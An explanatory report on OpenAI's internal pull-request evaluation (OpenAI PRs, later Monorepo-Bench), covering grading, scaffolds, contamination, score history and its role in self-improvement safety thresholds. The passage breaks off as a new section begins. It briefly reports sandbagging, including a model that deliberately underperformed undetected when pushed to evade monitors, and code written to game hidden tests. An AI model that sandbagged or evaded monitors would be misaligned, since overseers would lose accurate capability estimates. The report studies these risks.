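# AI developers' internal evaluations built from real pull requests on their own code

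## Why AI developers test models on their own code changes

A PR-replication test measures whether an AI model can reproduce a change that engineers made to real software. PR stands for pull request, the usual way programmers propose changes to shared code. The tester restores the code to its state before the change, gives the model a description of what the change should achieve, and then runs programs that check whether the model's version works. Some AI developers run these tests on their own private code, using changes their staff made. They treat the scores as a sign of how close a new model is to doing the job of an AI research engineer, who writes and repairs the software a company uses to train and study its models.

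The best-documented example is OpenAI's test, which the company reported as "OpenAI PRs" from January 2025 and as Monorepo-Bench in March and April 2026. OpenAI dropped it in July 2026 because new models were scoring too close to the maximum. The scores appeared in system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards. They mattered because OpenAI's safety policy ties certain precautions to how much a model could help with AI research, and low scores helped the company argue that its models had not reached the level that triggers those precautions.

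### From pull request to exam

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store of the current version and every earlier one. An engineer who wants to change something works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which shows line by line what she would add and remove and explains why. Colleagues review it and often ask for revisions. Meanwhile, the team runs automated tests, which are small programs that run pieces of the code and check that they do what they should. Once the reviewers approve and the tests pass, someone merges the branch into the main copy.

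In a hypothetical case, a team's training program crashes whenever it reads an empty data file. An engineer adds four lines of code that skip such files and print a warning, plus a test that runs the program on an empty file and checks that it finishes. A reviewer asks for a clearer warning, the engineer rewrites it, and the team merges the change.

A merged pull request that includes an explanation and a test has the parts of an evaluation task: a starting state (the code just before the merge), a goal (the engineer's explanation) and a check (the test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new). The AI developer doesn't have to invent the problem and knows it can be solved, because an engineer has already solved it. A large company merges changes like this all the time, so it has plenty of material for these tasks.

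Pull requests need some editing before they can be used as test problems. Engineers explain their changes to colleagues who know the background, which a model may not. Their tests may also depend on details of their solutions, such as the name of a function, and would then fail a correct answer that used another name. The evaluation also covers only part of an engineer's job, because by the time a pull request exists, someone has already decided that the problem is worth solving and roughly what a solution should look like.

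### What happens in a test run

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on code, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. For example, when the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and returns its contents. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. If a model tries to fix the empty-file bug three times, each time from a fresh copy of the code, it has produced three rollouts.

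When a rollout ends, the tester runs the hidden test, a program that checks the finished change. The model cannot see this test while working, because it might then write code that passes the test without fixing the bug. For the empty-file bug, it might write code that recognises the test's empty file by name and skips it.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, often averaged over several rollouts. If a model succeeds in two of three rollouts on one task and one of three on another, its pass@1 across the two tasks is 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses pass@1 over three rollouts for a test of attacks on web applications, to measure how consistently the model succeeds. For a set of simulated network break-ins, it counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success on each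 trial would score 10% by the first method and about 81% by the second (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81). Pass@1 is the better guide to whether someone could give the model a task and expect the model to complete it.

In the system card for its o3-mini model, OpenAI (2025) calculated margins of error for such scores by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of tasks, and warned that this can understate the uncertainty when the set is very small. These margins show how much the score might change if the model attempted the same tasks again, but not how much it might change on a different set of similar tasks. With only 20 tasks, each one is worth five percentage points.

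Contamination can also spoil a test over time. A test is contaminated when the model has already seen the tasks or their solutions, for example in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers gave Astra a description of a flaw from 2023 and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one, catalogued in 2024, and used that to break in. OpenAI concluded that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the results, and it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

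A test is saturated when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. On one set of tests in the same card, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override instructions it had to prioritize, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

Private code appealed to AI developers because it offers realistic tasks, taken from their own engineers' work, and because the answers are not on the internet, where a model could learn them during training. Keeping the answers off the internet protects the test only as long as the company also keeps the code, and discussion of it, out of its own training data.

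### Why the ability to do research engineering matters

Much of the work behind a new AI model is ordinary engineering: writing training code, running experiments, and finding out why a run failed. A model that could take over a good share of this work would speed up the development of its successor, which might then take over more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It makes "AI Self-improvement" one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks most closely, along with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

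The case for putting faster research on that list rests on oversight, since faster research does not kill anyone directly. OpenAI argues that if AI research sped up a great deal, new abilities and dangers could appear faster than the company's existing practices could find and contain them. One of those dangers is the loss of human control over the AI system. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, also includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of three main goals. A rising score on an engineering test is therefore both progress towards something OpenAI is trying to build and a warning under its safety policy.

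A model that is good at coding could plausibly speed up AI research, but coding is only part of the work. OpenAI argues that a bug in an experiment wastes computing power and delays the answer to a research question, so a model that finds bugs quickly could speed up progress "dramatically". Much the same argument applies to routine code changes. If, for example, writing and fixing code took up 40% of a research project, a model that did all of it instantly would make the project about 1.7 times as fast, because choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

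### The "High" threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024.

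Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if an improvement between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace held for several months. By the arithmetic above, a fivefold speed-up requires cutting four-fifths of the time, which faster coding alone would not achieve unless coding had taken up nearly all of the original time.

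If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a High rating in self-improvement, the framework lists only tighter security controls, while High ratings in the other two areas also call for safeguards against misuse. High serves mainly as an early marker, because OpenAI reasons that the safety research and security it would need at Critical take a long time to build, and that it should have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

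This definition describes an effect on a whole company. Nobody can observe that effect in the short time before a release, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the defined level. For one biology test, OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer questions about failed laboratory procedures, and set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action.

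### How a low score rules a threshold out

A model as useful as a good mid-career research engineer would manage most of the code changes that such engineers make, so a model that fails most of them is not that useful. However, a good score would not prove that a model qualifies as High, since reproducing finished changes is only part of an engineer's work.

In March 2026, OpenAI assessed whether GPT-5.4 warranted a High rating in cybersecurity and self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the model reached the indicative mark on every chosen test. OpenAI said strong results on those tests were necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and that it could not be certain the model had the abilities in question. It treated the model as High anyway because it could no longer rule the rating out. In self-improvement, OpenAI judged the scores on Monorepo-Bench and two other tests low enough to rule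 out High.

That second verdict depends on how one reads the threshold. The GPT-5.4 card shortens it to the equivalent of "a performant mid-career research engineer" and omits the framework's reference to the model's impact on every researcher. The short version is easier to compare with a test score, but it is a different claim. A model might be worse than a good engineer on most individual tasks and still raise a research group's output more than a human assistant would, because it costs little, works at all hours and can run in many copies at once. A test that grades one task at a time could miss that increase in output.

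The argument also assumes that the test brought out everything the model can do. OpenAI describes any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a better scaffold, longer rollouts or further training might draw out more. Showing that a model falls short of a threshold requires an upper bound. A very low score can still support that conclusion, since no likely improvement in the scaffold would raise a model that solves 5% of the tasks to the level of a mid-career engineer. The conclusion is much less secure when the score is closer to the threshold.

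A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says that where this is a danger, it should either find a testing method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This is not evidence that Astra held back on its engineering tests.

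For almost two years, OpenAI rated its released models below High on self-improvement. The rating mattered more at first, because under the rules in force in January 2025, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. It rated o3-mini below High because the model did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. The current framework followed in April 2025, and OpenAI also rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under it, below High. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 78.05% of a set of research-debugging tasks, which was still below the indicative threshold.

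In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model released outside the company to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. OpenAI had by then stopped using its pull request test, so all the published scores from that test date from when the company was ruling out High capability.

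Judging how well those scores supported that conclusion requires several kinds of evidence. This report first covers the PR-replication tests, then the tests OpenAI built from bugs and delays in its own research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have internal suites, and outsiders can inspect the tasks and grading in published tests of similar design. Observing real work inside the companies shows most directly whether the models speed up research.

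## How OpenAI's pull request test works

OpenAI described its pull request test in the o3-mini system card of January 2025 and reused that description, with small changes, until it dropped the test in July 2026. Each rollout follows the three steps common to PR-replication tests. The testers restore the old code and give the model a prompt, the model edits the files, and hidden tests check the result. In OpenAI's version, the model works with Python and command-line tools (programs that a user runs by typing commands). The rollout succeeds only if every test for that task passes, so a model that passes only some of them earns no credit.

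### Hints, browsing and grading errors

People wrote the prompts, the hidden tests and a set of hints. OpenAI mentions the hints in every version of the description but never explains them. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gives separate results for simulated network attacks with and without hints. In one scenario, the hints helped both models get further, although neither finished. For the pull request test, OpenAI gives only one score per model and doesn't say whether the models saw the hints. In a large codebase, finding the right file can take longer than editing it, so a hint that named the file could remove much of the work.

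The models worked without web browsing because OpenAI was concerned that its private code might leak onto the internet. A model could leak code by, for instance, pasting a few lines into a search engine. OpenAI's reasoning is clearest in the February 2025 card for deep research, a model it built to search the web. On public tests, such a model can also look up the answers. Deep research solved 29.6% of professional-level hacking puzzles with browsing, but only 17.7% once the testers removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online. The pull request tasks did not have this problem, because OpenAI's code is not on the internet.

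Disabling browsing as a precaution probably lowers the scores a little, because the model has to rely on memory for public software documentation that engineers routinely look up. On a set of unpublished virology questions, OpenAI found that browsing helped the model by turning up useful background, even though the answers were not online.

The scores also depend on whether a model can operate the scaffold. o3-mini solved none of the pull request tasks. It kept calling a command-line tool that did not exist, despite repeated examples and corrections, and OpenAI suspected that it followed instructions poorly and was confused about the tool format. In a different scaffold, a near-final version of o3-mini solved 61% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of similar tasks from open-source projects. Its score of zero on the pull request tasks is therefore weak evidence about its ability to write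 code.

Before testing o3-mini, OpenAI fixed grading errors that affected a minority of the tasks. It estimated that the fix might raise older models' scores by one to five percentage points, but it did not rerun those models, so the earliest comparisons mix scores from two versions of the grading.

### A worked example

The following task is invented, but it follows OpenAI's procedure. It concerns a training script, the program that teaches a model from data.

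Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step the script computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which determines how far and in which direction each parameter moves. Occasionally an odd batch of data produces an enormous gradient, and one bad step can ruin days of training. Gradient clipping prevents this by limiting the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length ‖g‖ of a gradient g exceeds the limit c, the script multiplies every entry by c/‖g‖, which shortens the step but keeps its direction. With two parameters, a gradient of (30, 40) has a length of 50, and a limit of 5 turns it into (3, 4).

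Suppose an engineer once added clipping to the script. The testers restore the script to the version before her change and write this prompt:

> Add gradient clipping to the training script. Read the limit from a new setting called max_grad_norm. If the gradient is longer than the limit, scale the whole gradient down to the limit. Record the gradient's pre-clipping length in the training log.

They also prepare three hidden tests:

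- **Large gradient:** run one step with a gradient of (30, 40) and a limit of 5, and check that the script uses (3, 4).
- **Small gradient:** run one step with (0.3, 0.4) and the same limit, and check that the gradient stays as it was.
- **Log entry:** run the large-gradient step again, look up "grad_norm" in the log, and check that its value is 50.

The small-gradient test also passes on the old script, because that script never changes a gradient. The test is meant to catch solutions that break something that already worked. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that every SWE-bench Verified task includes tests of this kind as well as tests that fail on the old code. OpenAI has not said whether its internal tasks include both kinds.

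In the first attempt, the model searches the code for the line that updates the parameters and adds the clipping just above it. Because the script logs other quantities under short names, the model records the gradient's length as "grad_norm". It tries the new code on a large gradient and stops. All three tests pass, and the attempt counts as a success.

In the second attempt, the model limits each entry separately, which turns (30, 40) into (5, 5). That gradient has a length of about 7.1, still over the limit, and points in a different direction. The large-gradient test fails and the other two pass, so the attempt scores zero. That score is reasonable because the script would run without crashing but distort some of its steps, and a researcher might spend a long time working out why training had gone slightly wrong.

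In the third attempt, the model clips correctly but records the length as "gradient_norm". The prompt didn't specify a name, and anyone reading the log would find the number. But the hidden test checks for "grad_norm", the name the original engineer chose, so this attempt also scores zero.

Pass@1 over the three attempts is 33%. An engineer reading the code would accept two of them, or 67%, and the average share of tests passed is 78%. The second and third attempts both count as failures, though one contains a real bug and the other only an unexpected name.

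How often the third kind of failure occurs depends on how the tests were written. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) attributes such failures in public benchmarks to tests that engineers wrote to check one particular change. Tests written specially for an evaluation can avoid the problem. For SWE-Lancer, a set of tasks from paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI had professional engineers write tests that operate the finished application through a browser, and had each set reviewed three times. OpenAI describes no such review for the pull request test, and "human-written" could mean that either the original engineers or evaluation staff wrote the tests.

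The all-or-nothing rule also makes the score sensitive to the number of tests. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would pass a task with three tests 51% of the time and a task with ten tests 11% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail several tests at once, but an extra test can still lower the score and can never raise it.

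Overly strict tests are a bigger problem here than in a product comparison, where the ranking may stay the same if every model loses a few points. OpenAI used low scores as evidence that its models fell short of a mid-career research engineer, and tests that reject correct work make that conclusion look better supported than it is.

### What the score leaves out

To succeed, a model has to find its way around a codebase, learn its conventions and write code that passes tests it cannot see. These are all part of a research engineer's job. OpenAI says of SWE-bench Verified that software engineers, too, have to write a change without knowing the correct tests in advance.

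However, the prompt already contains the result of earlier work. Before anyone asked for gradient clipping, someone had to notice that training was going wrong and rule out other causes, such as corrupt data or a faulty chip. If the prompt were "training failed on the third day; find out why and fix it", the solution might be the same few lines of code, but the task would be much harder. The prompt writers also know the finished solution, so they can include details that the original engineer had to discover. The test's difficulty therefore depends heavily on how much detail they give.

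Results from SWE-Lancer suggest that writing code and diagnosing a problem are separate skills. Some of its tasks ask the model to choose the best of several proposed fixes, and the model earns the job's fee for a correct choice. In April 2025, o4-mini came close to the top score on OpenAI's pull request test but earned at most $14,250 on these choices. The older o1 earned $137,125. OpenAI found that o4-mini had often misidentified the cause of the bug. In a pull request task, the prompt would usually have made the cause clear, or at least included instructions for fixing it.

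The test also leaves out experiments. The hidden tests in the example take a few seconds to check that the script clips gradients correctly, but they don't check whether clipping improves the trained model or whether the limit should be 5 or 1. To find out, an engineer would train the model several times with different limits, perhaps for days, and then decide whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. She would also have to decide whether the answer was worth the computing power.

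Other tests in OpenAI's suite cover some of this. In MLE-bench, OpenAI gives a model a graphics processor and 24 hours to build and train a solution to a past machine-learning competition. When OpenAI dropped the pull request test, it said it wanted realistic tasks that a model completes from start to finish. In one of the replacements, the model has to make a small language model train faster, and the test measures the result by running the training.

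The test also leaves out review and maintenance. In a real team, a colleague might ask the engineer to simplify her code or explain why she chose a limit, but the test ends when the model stops editing. A model could pass by pasting the same clipping code into four training scripts, and whoever later changed that code would have to find all four copies. METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers evidence that these omissions matter. The nonprofit, which tests AI models, reviewed a sample of an AI agent's changes to open-source projects and found none ready to merge as they stood, although the agent often passed the projects' own tests.

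The test also covers only changes that the team merged and that a program can check. Much research work meets neither condition. An engineer might spend two weeks showing that gradient clipping makes no difference and merge nothing, even though her result would save her colleagues from trying the same idea. A chart that makes a training problem easier to see is also valuable, but a program can't easily judge whether the chart is clear.

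In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini could carry out "well-specified coding tasks", as their results on SWE-bench Verified showed, but acknowledged that such tasks are much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant. It also cautioned that its interview questions for research engineers take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. OpenAI did not apply the caution about well-specified tasks to its pull request test, although those tasks also come with a description of the required change. Its overview of the evaluations labelled SWE-bench Verified "Real-world software engineering tasks" and the pull request test "Real world ML research tasks". In both tests, a model must reproduce a known change, and hidden tests grade its work. The main difference is that SWE-bench Verified uses code from open-source projects,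 while the pull request test uses OpenAI's own code.

### From OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI changed the label in 2026, along with the name. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, in which OpenAI still used the old name, and the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI introduced Monorepo-Bench, differ as follows:

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | OpenAI PRs | Monorepo-Bench |
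| Ability tested | "Real world ML research tasks" | "Real-world software engineering/ research-engineering tasks" |
| Source of the tasks | "directly from internal OpenAI pull requests" | "pull-request style contributions in a large internal repository" |
| Starting point | "a pre-PR branch of an OpenAI repository" | "a pre-change branch" |
| Stated purpose | Measuring progress towards automating an OpenAI research engineer's job | None given for this test |
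| Rule for success | All task-specific tests pass | All task-specific tests pass |

A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many projects. The new name shows that the tasks came from one large repository, while the older wording would also fit a test drawn from several. The new name also better describes what the test measures, because a monorepo often contains code for products and internal tools as well as research, and even a change to research code is an engineering task once someone has specified it.

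The new wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI changed the tasks. "Pull-request style" might be a looser description of the same collection of employees' changes, or it might mean that OpenAI had begun to include tasks written to resemble pull requests. OpenAI also removed the sentence about taking tasks directly from pull requests, which fits the second reading slightly better but is weak evidence.

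The three steps stayed almost identical, but that doesn't show that the tasks did too, because OpenAI often reuses text from one card to the next and does not always update it. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI described step two as the work of "ChatGPT agent", a system it had released in July. The December card for GPT-5.2-Codex still used the phrase. Probably nobody had corrected the sentence, though OpenAI may have run the later models in ChatGPT agent's scaffold. Similarly, in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI opened the section on self-improvement tests with its verdict on the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

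It is also hard to conclude anything from the lack of an announcement, because OpenAI explains some changes to its tests but not others. In November 2025, it listed the scenarios it had added to its simulated network attacks and explained the new scoring. But it gave no reason for removing PaperBench, a test of reproducing published AI research, which was among its self-improvement evaluations in December but not in February.

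In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well on Monorepo-Bench as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both of which it had tested under the benchmark's old name. It did not say whether it had retested the two older models or reused their earlier scores. If it reused the scores, it must have considered the two versions of the test comparable. If it retested the models, the February comparison is sound even if the tasks had changed, but a change in scores between December and February could come from the test rather than the models.

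## How OpenAI's scores moved from 2025 until the test was dropped

OpenAI published results from its pull request test from January 2025 to April 2026. The scores jumped at the start and then rose slowly. The exact rate is hard to determine because OpenAI usually gave the values only in a chart, with one sentence on which model had done best.

### The published results

The system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024, did not include the test. For that card, OpenAI tested autonomy with interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and a set of practical jobs such as renting a graphics processor online. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had copied o1's score from an earlier card, so it probably first published the score in January 2025, as a comparison for o3-mini.

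In the table, "chart" marks a value that OpenAI gave only in an image. The description beside it comes from the text of the system cards. "Points" are percentage points, and "Codex" in a model's name marks a version built for programming.

| Date | Model | Name of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | OpenAI PRs | Chart: 30 points below deep research |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI PRs | 0%, the lowest of the models compared |
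| February 2025 | deep research | OpenAI PRs | Chart: the highest score so far |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI PRs | Chart: 35 points below deep research |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI PRs | 44%, the highest score so far |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI PRs | 39% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI PRs | Chart: no comment on the score |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | OpenAI PRs | Chart: the highest score so far |
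| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI PRs | Chart: above GPT-5.1, "a new upper bound" |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs | Chart: the same score for both |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench | About the same as the two GPT-5.2 models |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench | Chart: "slightly higher than comparison models" |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench | Chart: "slightly higher than comparison models" |

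### The jump in early 2025

OpenAI's comments narrow down the early scores. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that deep research had beaten o1 "by 30%", and in the GPT-4.5 card it put deep research's lead over GPT-4.5 at 35%. These figures are percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, deep research scored 68% and o1 scored 48%, which OpenAI called an uplift of 20%.

GPT-4.5 cannot have scored below zero, so deep research must have solved at least 35% of the pull request tasks. In April, OpenAI called o3's 44% the highest score on the test. If that comparison included deep research, then deep research scored between 35% and 44%, o1 between 5% and 14%, and GPT-4.5 below 10%. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so most of the rise came with the move from the o1 generation of models to the o3 generation.

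Much of that step seems to have come from better use of tools. GPT-4.5 and deep research both scored 79% on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, which only require a short program. But on command-line jobs that take many steps, such as setting up a server to run another AI model, deep research scored 78% and GPT-4.5 scored 40%. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3 and o4-mini, saying they followed instructions and used tools better than o3-mini.

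o1 may have had a further handicap. OpenAI noted in December 2024 that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. For the practical jobs, OpenAI wrote a simple program that picked Python commands out of the model's answers and ran them. It has not said what o1 used in the pull request test.

An assistant that cannot handle tools is of little use to an engineer, so the jump was real progress towards the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. But the low scores before the jump are poor evidence of how well those models could write code.

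### Why o3-mini scored zero

o3-mini is the clearest case. It scored 92% on the interview coding questions but 0% on the pull request test, where it kept calling a tool that did not exist. OpenAI thought that the long exchanges this caused had probably hurt the model's performance further.

o3-mini's failure seems to have been specific to this scaffold. The model could use tools, since it had the highest success rate of any model tested on several of the practical jobs, which also involved Python and a command line. Refusals did not cause the failure, because a version without the extra safety training also scored 0%.

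o3-mini's results on SWE-bench Verified give an idea of how far a scaffold can move a score. OpenAI tested the model with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that takes a model through a fixed sequence of steps, and o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks. With OpenAI's own scaffold, in which the model edits files and debugs its changes with tools, it solved 61%. o1 scored 48% with Agentless, so the choice of scaffold decided whether o3-mini finished nine points behind o1 or thirteen points ahead.

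Most of the 22-point difference is probably due to the scaffold. The 61% came from a near-final version of o3-mini, but small changes to a model rarely change a score that much. The difference is half of o3's score on the pull request test.

A trend line that includes o3-mini's zero would therefore be misleading. It would rise from 0% in January to 44% in April, suggesting that OpenAI's models had learned to do this work from nothing in under three months. If the estimate of o1's score above is right, the rise from o1 was between 30 and 39 points.

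### Other breaks in the series

OpenAI applied the grading fix to o3-mini and later models but not to o1, so the fix affects the same early period. OpenAI first mentioned the fix in February 2025, a month after publishing o3-mini's result.

The estimated gain of one to five points for o1 would cut deep research's lead from 30 points to between 25 and 29, which is still large. The gain matters more for o1's own score. If o1 originally scored 10%, its corrected score would be between 11% and 15%, up to one and a half times the original. OpenAI wrote that the fix "did not significantly affect" the older models, which is a fair description of the trend but less so of the scores.

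Scores can also change between system cards without explanation. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1 had solved 40.9% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, but in January 2025 it gave o1's score as 48%, also with Agentless. The January figure came from a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks, but even if o1 had failed all 23 of the dropped tasks, removing them would have raised its score by only about two points. An updated o1 may explain the rest, since OpenAI warns that it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, whose scores may differ from those at launch.

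Scores for nominally the same model on a public test differed by seven points even with the same scaffold, which is a reason to compare scores only within a single chart. It would be risky to treat the difference between o3's 44% and a score in the GPT-5.5 chart as a year's progress, especially since OpenAI may have changed the tasks when the test's name changed in February 2026.

### Slow gains after April 2025

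In July 2025, OpenAI reported ChatGPT agent's score without comment and concluded that the system had not improved on the software engineering and research tasks that matter for self-improvement. In August, GPT-5's thinking version had the highest score so far on the pull request test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described its progress across all the self-improvement tests as "modest".

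OpenAI used the same word in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added that the model had exceeded GPT-5.1 and set a new upper bound, a comment it made about four of its five self-improvement tests. The comment ranks the models but doesn't show how far apart their scores were.

In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.3-Codex matched them in February 2026. OpenAI then described GPT-5.4 Thinking, and in April GPT-5.5, as slightly better than the models each was compared with.

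### Why the scores rose so slowly

The tasks were probably harder than those in public tests. In April 2025, a version of o3 without training to refuse harmful requests solved 71% of SWE-bench Verified, while o3 solved 44% of the pull request tasks. One reason may be that OpenAI's code is private. Popular open-source projects usually appear many times in a model's training data, but OpenAI's internal libraries and conventions are new to the model. Contamination may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI treated SWE-bench Verified as contaminated, so the 71% may overstate what o3 could do on new problems.

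Task difficulty is a better explanation for a low score than for one that stays flat. As models improve, they should start to solve some of the harder tasks, unless something else holds them back.

The models themselves may not have improved much at this kind of work, at least during 2025. OpenAI's results on two other tests of machine-learning work support this. On MLE-bench, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 each earned at least a bronze medal in 11% of competitions. In August, ChatGPT agent had the highest score, 9%, on a subset of 30 competitions. On PaperBench, the test of reproducing published AI research, o3 scored 18%, o1 23% and o4-mini 24%. OpenAI grades these tests by medals and detailed marking schemes, so a faulty hidden test in the pull request set could not have lowered these scores.

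Outside evidence from the same months suggests steady progress. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon. The estimate was an hour and a half for o3 and about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, with a range from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was two hours and 42 minutes, with a similarly wide range. METR considered this estimate in line with the earlier trend. Gains of that size fit OpenAI's description of "modest" improvement on its own tests.

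Poor elicitation is a weaker explanation for the later results. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it a suitable scaffold. Elicitation clearly failed with o3-mini, and OpenAI repeatedly described its scores as lower bounds. But o3 and later models could use the tools, so a failure on that scale probably didn't happen again.

OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used compaction in the pull request test, so the score may understate what the model could do. Compaction lets a model continue a long job after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI credited it with much of the model's improvement on cybersecurity tests, where the model was allowed up to ten context windows. METR tried compaction on its own tasks and did not find that the model performed significantly better than with METR's usual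 scaffold, which is some evidence that compaction would not have changed the pull request score much.

Faulty tasks would also explain the flat scores. If a hidden test rejects correct work, even a better model can pass only by luck. If, for example, a fifth of the tasks had such tests, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 80%, and progress would appear to stop as models approached that level. OpenAI had already found incorrect grading in the set once, and it has not published an audit of the remaining tasks.

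The results from early 2026 fit this explanation better than those from 2025, because the models still scored differently on other tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on Monorepo-Bench, but OpenAI reported that it scored 80% on simulated network break-ins, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking did only slightly better than its comparison models on Monorepo-Bench but "significantly better" on MLE-bench.

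These contrasts are only suggestive. One success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a break-in scenario, so a slightly more reliable model could score much higher. MLE-bench tests a different skill, training models, and GPT-5.4 Thinking may have improved more at that. Still, it would be odd for models to get better at several kinds of long technical work but barely improve at routine code changes, unless they had already solved most of the solvable tasks.

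The most plausible account combines these explanations. The o3 generation learned to use tools and solved the easier tasks. Later models in 2025 improved at a moderate pace on the harder tasks. By early 2026, flaws in the test itself were probably also affecting the scores.

### The end of the test

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated. Some of the replacement tests drew on problems in OpenAI's own research. The last result before that announcement was GPT-5.5's in April, which OpenAI showed only in a chart.

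A test can saturate well below 100%. If some tasks were faulty, the models could have reached the highest practical score at a lower level, and the test would have stopped distinguishing between them. Scores near 100% would mean that the models could make nearly all the changes in the set. If the scores had clustered lower, either the models or the tests might have caused the remaining failures, and only inspecting the tasks could show which.

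OpenAI used Monorepo-Bench in its safety ratings. In April 2026, it listed the test first among four whose results, it said, ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.5 in self-improvement. Three months later, it considered the test close to the end of its useful life. A model's score is not evidence that it falls short of a mid-career engineer if the model can make nearly all of the test's code changes, or if faulty tests kept its score down. In either case, Monorepo-Bench added little to the argument against a High rating, which had to rest on the other three tests.

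The argument was stronger in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini "perform poorly" on its more realistic tests. o3 had failed 56% of the pull request tasks. Even if a fifth of the tasks had been impossible to pass, it would have solved only 55% of the rest (44 out of 80). OpenAI's engineers had completed all of those changes, so it is very unlikely that o3 was as capable as they were and scored lower only because of faulty tasks.

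## The tests OpenAI built from its own research bugs and delays

A pull request task begins after someone has worked out what to change. OpenAI also built tests from the earlier stage, when researchers can see that something is wrong but don't know why. It ran one of these, OPQA, alongside the pull request test and dropped both in July 2026. Another, built from bugs in research experiments, is the first test in the suite that replaced them.

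A hypothetical bug illustrates the difference. A researcher trains a small model on a new mixture of data, and it performs worse than one trained on the old mixture. The fault is in the training script, not the mixture. Machine failures stopped the run twice, and each time it resumed, the script went back to the first data file. The model therefore trained on the early files three times and never reached the last ones.

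In a pull request task based on this bug, the model would be told to save the script's position in the data and restore it after an interruption. In a debugging task, the model would get the code and the records of the run, and would have to work out why the result was so poor. No crash or error message points to the part of the script that reads the data.

### Twenty problems that held up major projects

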